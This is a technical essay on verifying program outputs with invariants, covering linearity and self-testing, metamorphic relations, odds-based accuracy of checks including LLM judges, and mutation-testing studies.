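For small distances, a simpler argument gives a better lower bound on the probability of rejection. The nearest linear function always passes, so the test rejects f exactly when f differs from that function on one or all three of the inputs. The two functions differ at each input with probability δ, and any two of the inputs are independent, so the probability of rejection is at least 3δ − 6δ². Bellare and colleagues show that this bound is tight for distances up to 5/16.

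| Distance from nearest linear function | Rejected in one round, at least | Accepted in 20 rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 55% |
| 10% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 0.008% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.004% |

These figures do not depend on n, so testing a function of a thousand bits takes no more rounds than testing a function of ten bits. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) prove in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* that when the inputs are ordinary whole numbers, the number of queries also does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

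The test tolerates rare errors. According to the summary of the result in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026), a function close to a linear one fails with a probability at most proportional to its distance from the linear one. A program that is wrong on one input in a million will nearly always pass, even if that is the input its users need most. This distance counts all inputs equally. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) covers inputs in which ones are more or less common than zeros, and weights each input by its probability when measuring distance.

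With other kinds of addition, a function that is further from linear can be harder to catch. Bellare and colleagues describe an example by Don Coppersmith, a function that rounds a number to the nearest multiple of 3, with addition modulo some multiple of 3. It disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, but the test rejects it only 2/9 of the time, when both numbers round down or both round up. For instance, the test accepts 4 and 5, because they round to 3 and 6, whose sum is 9, the same as the rounded value of 4 + 5. In the same setting, if a function differs from the nearest linear function on 1/4 of inputs, the test rejects it at least 3/8 of the time.

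### Errors that satisfy a relation everywhere

Suppose a program should report whether an n-bit string contains an odd number of ones, but a bug makes it return 0 for every input. It is wrong on half of all inputs, yet it passes every round of the linearity test because the zero function is linear (0 + 0 = 0). Another 2ⁿ − 2 linear functions are also wrong on exactly half the inputs and pass every round. The test shows that the program's function is close to some linear function but, as O'Donnell notes, doesn't show which one.

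Known values can rule out wrong functions that satisfy the relation. The correct function returns 1 for any string with exactly one 1. Checking this with the 1 in the first position rules out half of all linear functions, including the zero function, and checking it for all n positions leaves only the correct one.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second relation to their test for programs that compute f(x) = x mod R, the remainder of x on division by R. Warmbrand (2003) explains both relations in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The first is linearity, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and the second is the neighbour test, f(z + 1) = f(z) + 1, both modulo R. A program that always returns zero passes the first and fails the second every time. A program whose answers are all too high by 1 does the reverse. Only the correct function satisfies both relations on all inputs.

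Their tester for multiplication modulo R uses similar relations. For 99% confidence, it needs about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 192 of the neighbour test, however large the numbers are. At that confidence, it passes programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least one in 16. There is no guarantee for programs with error rates between those two.

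A multiplication program that is wrong on one input in 16 can still give reliable answers. To multiply x by y, we split each into two random parts, use the program to compute the four products of the parts, and add them up. All four products are right at least three quarters of the time, so the most common total over about 55 repetitions is correct with 99% probability.

Integer multiplication needs only one relation, because the relation contains part of the answer. The tester adds two random numbers below 2ⁿ and subtracts 2ⁿ if the sum reaches 2ⁿ. This subtraction must lower the product with y by exactly y × 2ⁿ, so a program that always returns zero fails whenever the sum reaches 2ⁿ.

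Segura and colleagues count identity checks such as Blum's among the forerunners of metamorphic testing, which got its name in 1998. Like an identity check, a metamorphic relation accepts every function that has the property it describes, including wrong ones such as the zero function, however many inputs the tester tries.

The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for any function symmetric about π/2. Segura and colleagues also mention a stronger identity from work on fault tolerance: sin(a + b) = sin(a) sin(π/2 − b) + sin(π/2 − a) sin(b). The table shows the results of checking six wrong functions against both relations and two known values.

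| Program returns | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | Identity for a + b | sin(π/2) = 1 | sin(π/6) = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1/2 | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| −sin(x) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 2 sin(x) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| sin³(x) | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| sin(5x) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

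Each known value alone rejects four of the six functions, more than the second relation does. But sin(5x) passes all four checks. Rejecting it requires a less convenient value, such as sin(1) ≈ 0.84, where the program returns −0.96.

### Why most tasks have no such proof

The proofs for remainders and matrices use the difference between the wrong answer and the right one, which is a nonzero number or matrix. Algebra limits how often the check can give zero for a nonzero difference. This method doesn't work for summaries of a report, because one summary can't be subtracted from another.

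The linearity test also relies on reducing a question to random ones of the same kind. To find f(x), one can choose a random y and ask for f(y) and f(x + y). Each of these inputs is random even if x is not. Warmbrand calls this random self-reducibility and lists tasks that have it, including modular exponentiation and polynomial multiplication. Medical diagnosis lacks it, because a doctor cannot work out one patient's diagnosis by combining those of random patients.

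The relations must also hold exactly, which is hard to ensure for ordinary language. When a program rounds its results, the proofs need extra assumptions about how large the discrepancies can be.

The program must also compute a fixed function, with each answer depending only on its own input. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time. If it receives x, y and x + y in one conversation, it can produce a third answer that fits the first two.

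Finally, the tester must work differently from the program. Warmbrand warns against testing a program by comparing it with a second one, because whoever wrote the second may have made the same mistake. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld rule out such comparisons by requiring the tester to run faster than any correct program for the task, not counting the time the tested program takes. Checking one translation of a contract against a second translation does not meet that requirement.

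The World Cup relation holds exactly, but a forecaster who halves every probability will still satisfy it for every team in every tournament. No theorem limits how common such errors are.

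## What a passed check says about correctness

Suppose an invariant accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. The probability that a passing answer is correct also depends on how often its source, such as a program or a language model, produces correct answers, so it is not necessarily 80%.

Among 1,000 answers from a source that is right 70% of the time, all 700 correct answers pass the check and so do 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are correct. If the source is right only 10% of the time, 100 correct answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so only 36% of the accepted answers are correct.

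### The odds formula

The odds of an answer being correct are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If the source is right with probability p, an answer is right and passes with probability p × (1 − false-rejection rate). It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × false-acceptance rate. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − false-rejection rate) ÷ false-acceptance rate.

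In the example, a pass multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The odds rise from 7/3 to 35/3 for the first source and from 1/9 to 5/9 for the second. Doctors use the same formula for diagnostic tests. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) applies it to systems that generate answers and then check them, and notes that a check with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged because it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

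The formula also gives the false-acceptance rate needed for a given level of confidence. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the odds must reach 19 to 1. The invariant can then accept at most 12% of the first source's wrong answers, or 0.6% of the second's.

False rejections affect failures more than passes. If the check also rejects 20% of correct answers, the ratio falls from 5 to 4, and an answer from the first source that passes has a 90% chance of being correct instead of 92%. But a failure no longer proves that the answer is wrong. Of the 1,000 answers, 140 correct ones and 240 wrong ones now fail, so a rejected answer has a 37% chance of being correct.

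*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from a check as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the source. The gain is 22 percentage points for the first source and 26 for the second. At a false-acceptance rate of 20%, the largest possible gain is 38 points, for a source that is right 31% of the time. The gain is small if the source is nearly always right, because there are few errors to remove, or nearly always wrong, because too many errors get past the check.

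### The rate belongs to the source as well

The formula uses the false-acceptance rate for this source's own errors, which can be very different from another source's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 language models, none newer than 2024, wrote for the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The benchmark's original tests served as the check, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. (Tests with known outputs are not invariants, but the arithmetic is the same.) The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the false-acceptance rate rose almost in step with accuracy.

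Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found it far larger for the strong model than for the weak one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had earlier used the same data to measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or "false positives", and found it higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because one share can rise while the other falls. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, Iyengar's rates imply that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

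The rate can also vary between tasks for a single source. Suppose half of the first source's 1,000 answers are to easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are to hard ones, where it is right 50% of the time. If all 60 wrong answers that pass are to hard questions, an accepted answer is certain to be right on an easy question but only 81% likely to be right on a hard one. The overall figure of 92% is correct for an answer picked at random from all accepted answers, but not for either kind of question.

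Iyengar found that ignoring differences in error rates between questions leads to bad predictions. Eight language models judged answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and their error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar estimated how much accuracy would improve if a majority of nine judgements, instead of a single one, decided whether to accept each of 64 candidate answers. The estimate was 10.0 percentage points using average error rates and 4.6 using each question's own rates. The actual improvement was 4.8.

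### How many bits a verdict provides

The odds formula applies once you have seen an answer pass. To judge a check before using it, you can use the mutual information between its verdict and correctness, which is the average amount by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* describes mutual information as the accepted measure of how much information a diagnostic test extracts.

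The uncertainty about an answer that is right with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, measured as entropy, is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. For the source that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.88 bits before the check. A pass, which happens 76% of the time, raises the probability that the answer is correct to 92% and leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty. A failure proves that the answer is wrong and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.76 × 0.40 = 0.30 bits, so the check's result provides 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58 bits of information on average.

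For the source that is right 10% of the time, the same check provides only 0.21 of a possible 0.47 bits, and nearly all of its value comes from failures. A pass increases the uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.94 bits, because an answer that was probably wrong now has closer to even odds of being right.

The bits a verdict provides about correctness are different from the bits an invariant removes from the set of possible answers. Correctness is a yes-or-no question, so a verdict can provide at most one bit about it. Transitivity removes 23.2 bits from the possible comparisons of ten items, but a ranked list always satisfies it, so the verdict on one provides no bits. By contrast, ascending order removes only 1.4 bits in the sorting example, but if a source is right 70% of the time and its only error is to return the list unchanged, the verdict provides all 0.88 bits needed to determine whether an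 answer is correct.

### Several invariants together

Suppose two invariants each accept 20% of wrong answers and neither rejects correct ones. How strongly passing both supports an answer's correctness depends on whether they accept the same wrong answers.

| Errors the two invariants miss | Wrong answers accepted by both | Accepted answers correct, if the source is right 70% of the time | If it is right 10% of the time |
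|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 20% | 92% | 36% |
| Independent | 4% | 98% | 74% |
| Never the same one | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the checks are independent, their ratios multiply. Independent here means that one check accepting a wrong answer doesn't change the chance that another accepts it. (The same must hold for correct answers if the checks sometimes reject those.) In Aksu's example, a source is right 55% of the time and each check has a ratio of 4, so an answer that passes five independent checks has a 99.9% chance of being right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar product to combine the verdicts of several unreliable language-model judges.

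Real checks are often far from independent, so two checks together may accept many more or many fewer wrong answers than independence would predict. In the sorting example, "same sum" and "same elements" would together accept about 4% of wrong answers if they were independent, but they accept 19%. Ascending order and "same elements" would together accept about 7% if they were independent, but they accept none.

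Language-model judges tend to miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of wrong answers. If the eight judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the 11,015 wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one therefore didn't help. It raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%.

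Aksu also proves that, more generally, checks that all use the same evidence cannot together do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. For example, a hundred different checks on the last digit of a product are no more useful than knowing what the last digit should be.

### Choosing the next invariant

The value of adding an invariant depends on its marginal rejection, the share of wrong answers that it rejects but all the existing invariants accept. Suppose A rejects 80 of 100 wrong answers. B rejects 75, all of which A also rejects, and C rejects only 15, all of which A accepts. B alone is a much better check than C, but adding B to A leaves the joint false-acceptance rate at 20%, while adding C cuts it to 5%.

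Published rates for single invariants are little help in choosing which ones to combine. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports that the best metamorphic relation for BBMap, a program that analyses DNA sequences, caught 60% of mutants, the next best 36% and the weakest 3%. The best two together could catch anywhere from 60% to 96%, depending on how many mutants both catch, which these figures don't show.

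A simple way to choose invariants is to start with the one that rejects the most wrong answers, then repeatedly add the one that rejects the most of those remaining. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) suggests stopping when the next relation would add less than some threshold. This method doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers, one invariant rejects numbers 21 to 80, another rejects 1 to 50 and a third rejects 51 to 100. The method picks the first and then needs the other two, which would have been enough without it. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the smallest set of relations is equivalent to set cover, a problem with no known efficient exact solution. For n wrong answers, the simple method never needs more than 1 + ln n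 times the minimum number of invariants, and no efficient method is likely to guarantee much better.

Invariants may catch few wrong answers that other tests miss. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) wrote 12 sets of invariant tests for an air traffic control simulator that already had ordinary hand-written tests. Of 366 mutants, the invariants caught only 3 that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the invariants missed.

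This was partly because some invariants took their expected values from the code they were testing. One test required the loop that a waiting aircraft flies to be within 6% of the expected width. A mutant that lowered the aircraft's speed made the loop 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function and the same wrong speed. When Canedo used a speed from published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program.

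This is a single system, and Canedo wrote both sets of tests. The overlap was smaller in a study of 40 Python projects by Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz, which Canedo cites. Of the 1,610 mutants that any test caught in that study, ordinary tests caught 1,365 and tests of general properties caught 467. The property tests therefore caught 245 mutants, or 15% of the total, that the ordinary tests missed. The number of tests needed also matters, since Canedo's invariants still caught 6 to 33 times as many mutants per test as the hand-written tests did.

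### How many wrong answers are enough

A measured false-acceptance rate is an estimate from a sample of wrong answers. If an invariant accepts a share f of n independent wrong answers, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n). For 20 acceptances out of 100, it is 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. For the source that is right 10% of the time, between 28% and 48% of accepted answers could therefore be correct. With 200 acceptances out of 1,000, the interval for the false-acceptance rate narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%.

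An invariant that accepts none of the sampled wrong answers may still accept others. If it accepts a fraction f of all wrong answers, the chance of seeing no acceptances in n independent tries is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on f. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect. With 300 wrong answers and no acceptances, the bound is about 1%. Putting 1% into the odds formula for the source that is right 10% of the time gives 92%, compared with 36% before. Showing that at least 95% of this source's accepted answers are correct would take about 510 independent wrong answers with no acceptances.

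Wrong answers are often not independent, though. Suppose the 300 consist of ten attempts at each of 30 problems, and the model makes the same mistake every time it attempts a given problem. The sample then contains only 30 different errors, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%.

In less extreme cases, n answers whose verdicts have a correlation of γ count as about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent answers. Aksu gives this formula for votes. With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at a problem count as 1.8 independent answers, and the whole sample counts as 55. If the invariant rejects every answer, however, the verdicts are all the same and the correlation can't be estimated from them. The cautious choice is then to count problems instead of answers.

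Accounting for repeated attempts at the same question can more than triple standard errors, according to work by Miller cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models. Tripling the standard error is like having one ninth as many answers. Using several models helps only partly, because their errors overlap as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

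### Which errors to count, and how often

Suppose 240 of a source's 300 wrong answers contain the same error, which the invariant always catches. The other 60 each contain a different error, and the invariant accepts 30 of them. Counting every wrong answer gives a false-acceptance rate of 30/300, or 10%. Counting each distinct error once gives 30/61, or 49%.

The first figure is the right one for the odds formula, as long as the source keeps making the same errors at the same rates. The second is a better guide to how well the invariant catches unfamiliar errors. If someone fixes the common slip so that those 240 answers become correct, the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50%, though the invariant hasn't changed. The share of accepted answers that are correct still rises from 96% to 97%, if the source was originally right 70% of the time. Something similar may explain why the HumanEval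 tests miss a larger share of GPT-4o's errors, if stronger models mostly stop making the mistakes that are easiest to catch.

Software testers have the same problem with mutants. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) notes that a test that catches N identical mutants shows only one thing but raises the mutation score by N. Many other mutants are redundant because any test that catches some harder mutant catches them too. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites two studies in which only 9% and 10% of the mutants of Java programs were not redundant, and for C programs the figure was 1%. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes a large study that found that removing redundant mutants can change an experiment's conclusions.

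A detection rate measured in one setting is hard to reuse in another, because the mix of errors will be different. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) tested a set of relations on 709 mutants, and they caught 105, or 15%. In an earlier study with a narrower set of mutants, the same relations had caught 19 of 24, or 79%. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of only selected types of mutation.

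Reporting a separate rate for each class of error solves part of this problem, because readers can weight the classes themselves. Casting out nines accepts 2% of single wrong digits and 100% of swapped neighbours. If one error in ten is a swap and the rest are single wrong digits, its false-acceptance rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 12%. If half are swaps, the rate is 51%.

However, the classes have to be narrow enough. Li and colleagues show that choosing relations by class of error can leave out relations needed for individual errors within a class. The 2% miss rate for single wrong digits is also an average. Casting out nines misses every 0 written as 9 and every 9 written as 0, but catches all other single wrong digits. Narrower classes also need more data. If 300 wrong answers fall evenly into ten classes and the invariant rejects them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for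 each class is about 10%, even if the answers are independent.

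## Putting errors in on purpose and counting which are caught

Most published figures on the strength of metamorphic relations come from mutation testing, in which testers plant errors in copies of a correct program and count how many copies the relations expose.

### Making and killing mutants

*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the Apache Commons Math library, a short Java method that raises a whole number k to the power e. The procedure has five steps.

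1. Check that the original program satisfies the invariant on all test inputs.
2. Let a tool make copies with one small edit each. It may turn b + c into b − c, replace "and" with "or", or delete a line. One mutant of the power method lacks the line that repeatedly squares k.
3. Discard equivalent mutants, whose edit changes nothing about the program's behaviour. The power method loops while e is not zero. Changing this to "while e is greater than zero" makes no difference, because the method refuses negative exponents at the start.
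4. Run the test inputs on the remaining mutants. For a metamorphic relation, a test consists of an original input and at least one follow-up input derived from it.
5. Count a mutant as killed if the invariant fails on at least one test, and divide the kills by the number of non-equivalent mutants. This is the mutation score.

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so step 3 usually involves reading the surviving mutants by hand or treating a mutant as equivalent if it behaves like the original on many inputs.

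Just and Schweiggert, in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, list three conditions for killing a mutant: the program must execute the edited code, the edit must change the program's internal state, and the change must reach the output. When an invariant checks the output, the wrong output must also violate the invariant. A low score can therefore result from the inputs or from the invariant. To separate the two, they first compare each mutant's output with the original program's, which acts as a full oracle, and then apply the invariant only to the mutants this comparison kills. In their example, the full oracle kills 882 of 900 mutants, and the invariant kills 750 of those 882. The inputs score 98% and the invariant scores 85%, which multiply to give the overall mutation score of 83%.

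### Do small edits resemble real mistakes?

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward made the case for mutation testing in 1978, based on two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so their errors look like small edits. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch most complex ones.

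Some real bugs look like mutants. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?*, found three bugs in two published programs that they had meant to use as correct originals. One bug was a line that set entry 0 of an array to 1 when it should have set entry 1. Another was a line that added up values from the wrong array, apparently items' weights instead of their profits.

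In 1992 Jeff Offutt tested the coupling effect on three small programs. Tests that killed all the single-edit mutants also killed nearly all the mutants with two edits. In 2014 René Just and others examined 357 real faults from five Java projects. For 73% of them, the test that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the project's other tests had missed. The other 27% had no matching mutant. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and others found that among test suites of equal size, a higher mutation score was only weakly associated with finding more real faults.

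In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that simple coding slips are coupled to complex ones. But they argue that this doesn't automatically extend to errors of scientific judgement, such as choosing a less accurate method for solving an equation.

A more basic problem for invariants is that the coupling effect is a claim about tests that compare the output with the right answer. An invariant may catch a small error and miss a much bigger one. For example, one relation for the power method is that kᵉ must equal k times kᵉ⁻¹. This relation catches the mutant with the missing line but accepts a program that returns zero for every input.

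### A mutation score is a rate per program

The mutant with the missing line returns k raised to the number of ones in the binary form of e. The table shows its answers for k = 2, where the relation requires each answer to be twice the one before.

| Exponent e | Correct answer | Mutant's answer | Twice its answer for e − 1 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | rejects |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | accepts |
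| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | rejects |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 4 | accepts |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 8 | rejects |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 8 | accepts |

All six answers are wrong, and the relation accepts half of them. Ayerdi and colleagues count a miss whenever a relation holds for a pair of runs in which at least one output is wrong, so the false-acceptance rate here is 50%. But a single test with an even exponent kills the mutant, so it counts as a full success in the mutation score.

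In general, suppose that a mutant gives wrong outputs on n of the test inputs and that the relation catches each of these independently with probability q. Then

probability of a kill = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of wrong outputs caught | Kills with 10 failing inputs | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 20% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

A relation that catches only 5% of wrong outputs thus kills 92% of the mutants that fail on 50 inputs. If someone mistakes this 92% for a rejection rate and uses the relation to check single answers from a source that is right 70% of the time, they will expect about 97% of the accepted answers to be correct. Only 71% will be, because the relation accepts 285 of the 300 wrong answers in every 1,000.

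The two rates can also rank relations in opposite orders. Suppose one relation catches every wrong output from half of the mutants and none from the other half, while a second catches 5% of the wrong outputs from every mutant. If each mutant fails on 50 inputs, the first has a mutation score of 50% and the second a score of 92%. Yet the first is better for checking single answers, because it catches half of all wrong outputs, ten times as many as the second.

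Independence is often a poor assumption. With the power method, a tester who uses only odd exponents will never kill the mutant, however many tests they run. So solving the formula for q can't convert a mutation score into a rate per answer, even if the number of failing inputs is known. The studies below give rates per program, and most omit how often a relation caught each wrong output.

### Five relations on an image encoder

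Just and Schweiggert tested the first stages of a program that compresses images into the JPEG2000 format. These stages, about 4,400 lines of Java, split a colour image into three components and represent each one as a coarse version of the picture and the differences between pixels.

They used random images, for which nobody knows the right output. Image size mattered because some sizes made the program run every line and branch of a stage but still left mutants alive. They therefore looked for sizes with which a full oracle could kill all the non-equivalent mutants, so that any survivors would be due to the relations and not the inputs.

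The mutants came in two pools. The 1,977 "traditional" mutants have edits inside a calculation, such as a minus in place of a plus. The 206 "class-based" mutants have errors in how parts of the program fit together, such as setting a component's height instead of its width.

| Change to the image | Required change in the output | Traditional mutants killed | Class-based mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
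| Add a constant to every colour value | Only the coarse picture changes | 89% | 73% |
| Multiply every colour value by a constant | Everything scales | 87% | 71% |
| Swap rows and columns | Rows and columns swap | 91% | 58% |
| Add a margin of zeros | Everything shifts | 84% | 41% |
| Invert the colours | Everything inverts | 81% | 42% |
| Best two relations for each pool | | 96% | 94% |
| All five | | 96% | 97% |

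Swapping rows and columns is the best relation for errors inside a calculation, but only the third best for errors between parts.

The gain from a second relation also depends on the pool of mutants. On the traditional mutants, the best relation missed 178 and the next best missed 211. If their misses had been independent, about 19 mutants would have escaped both, but 88 did. On the class-based mutants, the best two missed 55 and 60, and only 13 escaped both, slightly fewer than the 16 expected under independence. Individually, the class-based pair caught a smaller share of mutants than the traditional pair, but together they caught nearly as large a share because their misses overlapped less.

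These scores include mutants that crash, which people can detect without a relation. About 40% of the traditional mutants and 20% of the class-based ones crashed. If all five relations got credit for every crash, their kill rates on the remaining mutants were roughly 69% to 85% for the traditional pool, instead of 81% to 91%, and 26% to 67% for the class-based pool, instead of 41% to 73%.

Just and Schweiggert then designed a stronger relation by adding a second random image to the first, instead of a constant. The output for the sum must equal the sum of the two outputs. This relation killed 93% of the traditional mutants and 89% of the class-based ones. When they also swapped the rows and columns of the combined image, the figures rose to 96% and 97%. These were about the same as for all five original relations, and each test needed only three runs of the program.

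This last relation is a version of the linearity test, so an encoder that returned zeros for every image would pass. None of the mutants in the 96% has an error that large, so the score does not reflect the problem.

### How many relations replace a full oracle

Liu and colleagues asked how well a set of relations can substitute for knowing the right output. They used five Java programs of between 153 and 929 lines, with 4,733 mutants in total. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing took a three-hour course and then had 90 minutes per program to write as many relations as they could. They produced 110 different relations. The trainers removed the 11 that were false, usually after less than a minute's reading, and the experiment used the other 99.

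Each relation's kills fall somewhere between two benchmarks. At the lower end, a tester without any oracle notices only crashes. At the upper end, a tester compares every output with the original program's. The measure is the share of this gap that the relations close:

share closed = (kills with relations − kills by crashing) ÷ (kills with a full oracle − kills by crashing).

If crashes alone expose 300 mutants, a relation kills 600 and a full oracle kills 700, the relation closes 75% of the gap between crashes and the full oracle. This percentage corrects for the crashes that inflate the encoder figures.

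Of the 99 individual relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap and 14 closed less than 10%. Even within one program, which finds the nearest neighbours of a point, three of the 16 relations closed at least 90% and five closed less than 10%.

| Program | Relations found | Average number needed to close 90% of the gap | Gap closed by all relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 16 | 5 | 96% |
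| Simplifying an automaton | 16 | 4 | 103% |
| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| Covering a set | 18 | 6 | 100% |

The third column covers relations picked at random from those the students found. Figures can exceed 100% because a relation creates its own follow-up inputs, some of which exposed mutants that the full oracle's random inputs did not. Each method was allowed about 1,000 inputs.

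The weakest sets seemed to consist of relations about the same property of the program. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked four experienced people to each group the relations by their own idea of similarity. Picking relations from different groups gave both significantly more kills and more consistent results than picking at random in 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program. Only one combination showed neither improvement.

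Relations may also catch more faults than conditions on a single output. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which metamorphic relations consistently found more faults than assertions, which are conditions that programmers write into the code. However, the relations took more computing.

The three real bugs provide a small check on natural errors. The matrix bug violated 17 of the 22 relations for that program (77%), and the two knapsack bugs violated 11 (41%) and 19 (70%) of the 27 for theirs. These shares are in line with the mutant results, but three bugs are very few, and all were easy to find, since the first relations anyone tried exposed them.

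Three to six relations nearly matched an oracle at detecting a broken program when they could use up to 1,000 runs. This doesn't imply that one answer satisfying six relations is nearly certain to be right. The programs also performed well-defined textbook tasks, chosen so that students would understand them.

### Letting a program search for relations

GenMorph, Ayerdi and colleagues' system, uses mutants to find relations automatically. It runs the original method and its mutants on many pairs of inputs. The follow-up input might be, for example, the first input with one subtracted from the exponent. GenMorph then evolves candidate conditions on the two outputs, favouring those that hold for all the correct runs and fail for as many of the wrong ones as possible.

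A relation can fit the correct runs by chance. On a few examples, "kᵉ never equals kᵉ⁻¹" fits as well as the true relation, but it fails when k is 0 or 1. GenMorph therefore uses two other tools to search for correct runs that violate each candidate, and discards the candidate if they find one.

On 23 Java methods from three libraries, it produced effective relations for 18. Ayerdi and colleagues count relations as effective when the mutation score is above 20%, a low threshold next to the encoder results. The relations also made automatically generated test suites better at catching faults, in 14 of the 23 methods for one test generator and 7 for another.

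The method needs a program whose outputs are already correct. If the original program has a bug, GenMorph learns relations that fit the buggy outputs, which is why Ayerdi and colleagues say a person might have to check them. The method is therefore useful for catching new errors in later versions of a program, but much less useful for tasks where nobody has a trusted answer to start from.

### The same relations, different mutants

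The same relations for a nearest-neighbour classifier killed 79% of mutants in one study and 15% in a later one. Chance can't explain the fall, because even with only 24 mutants, the first study's result is compatible only with a true rate between 58% and 93%.

*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, the later study, also has an inconsistency. It reports overall kill rates of 44% and 35% on random samples of 100 mutants from each of its two mutation tools. Only 100 of its 709 mutants came from the second tool, so if those are the 100 it sampled, they account for about 35 of its 105 kills. That leaves 70 kills among the 609 mutants from the first tool, or 11%. A random sample of 100 of those should give a kill rate between 6% and 17%, not 44%. The paper also reports that kill rates fell as the number of mutants grew from 100 to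 600, but a larger random sample should only make the estimate more precise. The 15% kill rate for all 709 mutants is therefore doubtful, though even 44% would be far below 79%.

Two choices make the classifier's scores look worse than the encoder's. The classifier study removed mutants that crash, whereas Just and Schweiggert counted them as kills. It also kept every mutant whose edited code ran, without first checking how many changed any of the classifier's predictions on the test data. The output is one of five labels, so many slightly wrong calculations will still produce the right label. Even a full oracle would miss those errors on the same inputs, so a low score can reflect weak inputs as well as weak relations.

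Rankings of relations seem to carry over between tools better than kill rates do, at least when the tools make similar edits. In the classifier study, the same two relations were the strongest on the samples from both tools. One relation renames the classes, and the other copies most of the classes under new names. Individual relations killed between 10% and 37% of a sample of 100 mutants.

*Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* ranked relations by how many mutants from one tool they caught, then tried that order on mutants from another tool, after removing any that repeated an edit from the first. It did this on three systems, including BBMap, the DNA program where single relations caught between 3% and 60% of mutants. The order came close to the best possible one for the new mutants, and for some programs four relations were enough where a random order needed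 eight.

Both tools make small local edits, though. In the encoder experiment, where the second pool had a different kind of error, the relation that ranked first on the first pool ranked third on the second.

### Errors that need domain knowledge

Li and colleagues wanted mutants with errors that a scientist might make. They took 12 short programs, including a simulation of a chaotic system, a matrix decomposition and a small neural network, and asked three language models to write mutants that each break one of five properties. For example, a mutant might violate a conservation law, or its results might no longer converge as they should. This produced 292 usable mutants. (Errors that a model makes on request may differ from those it makes by accident.)

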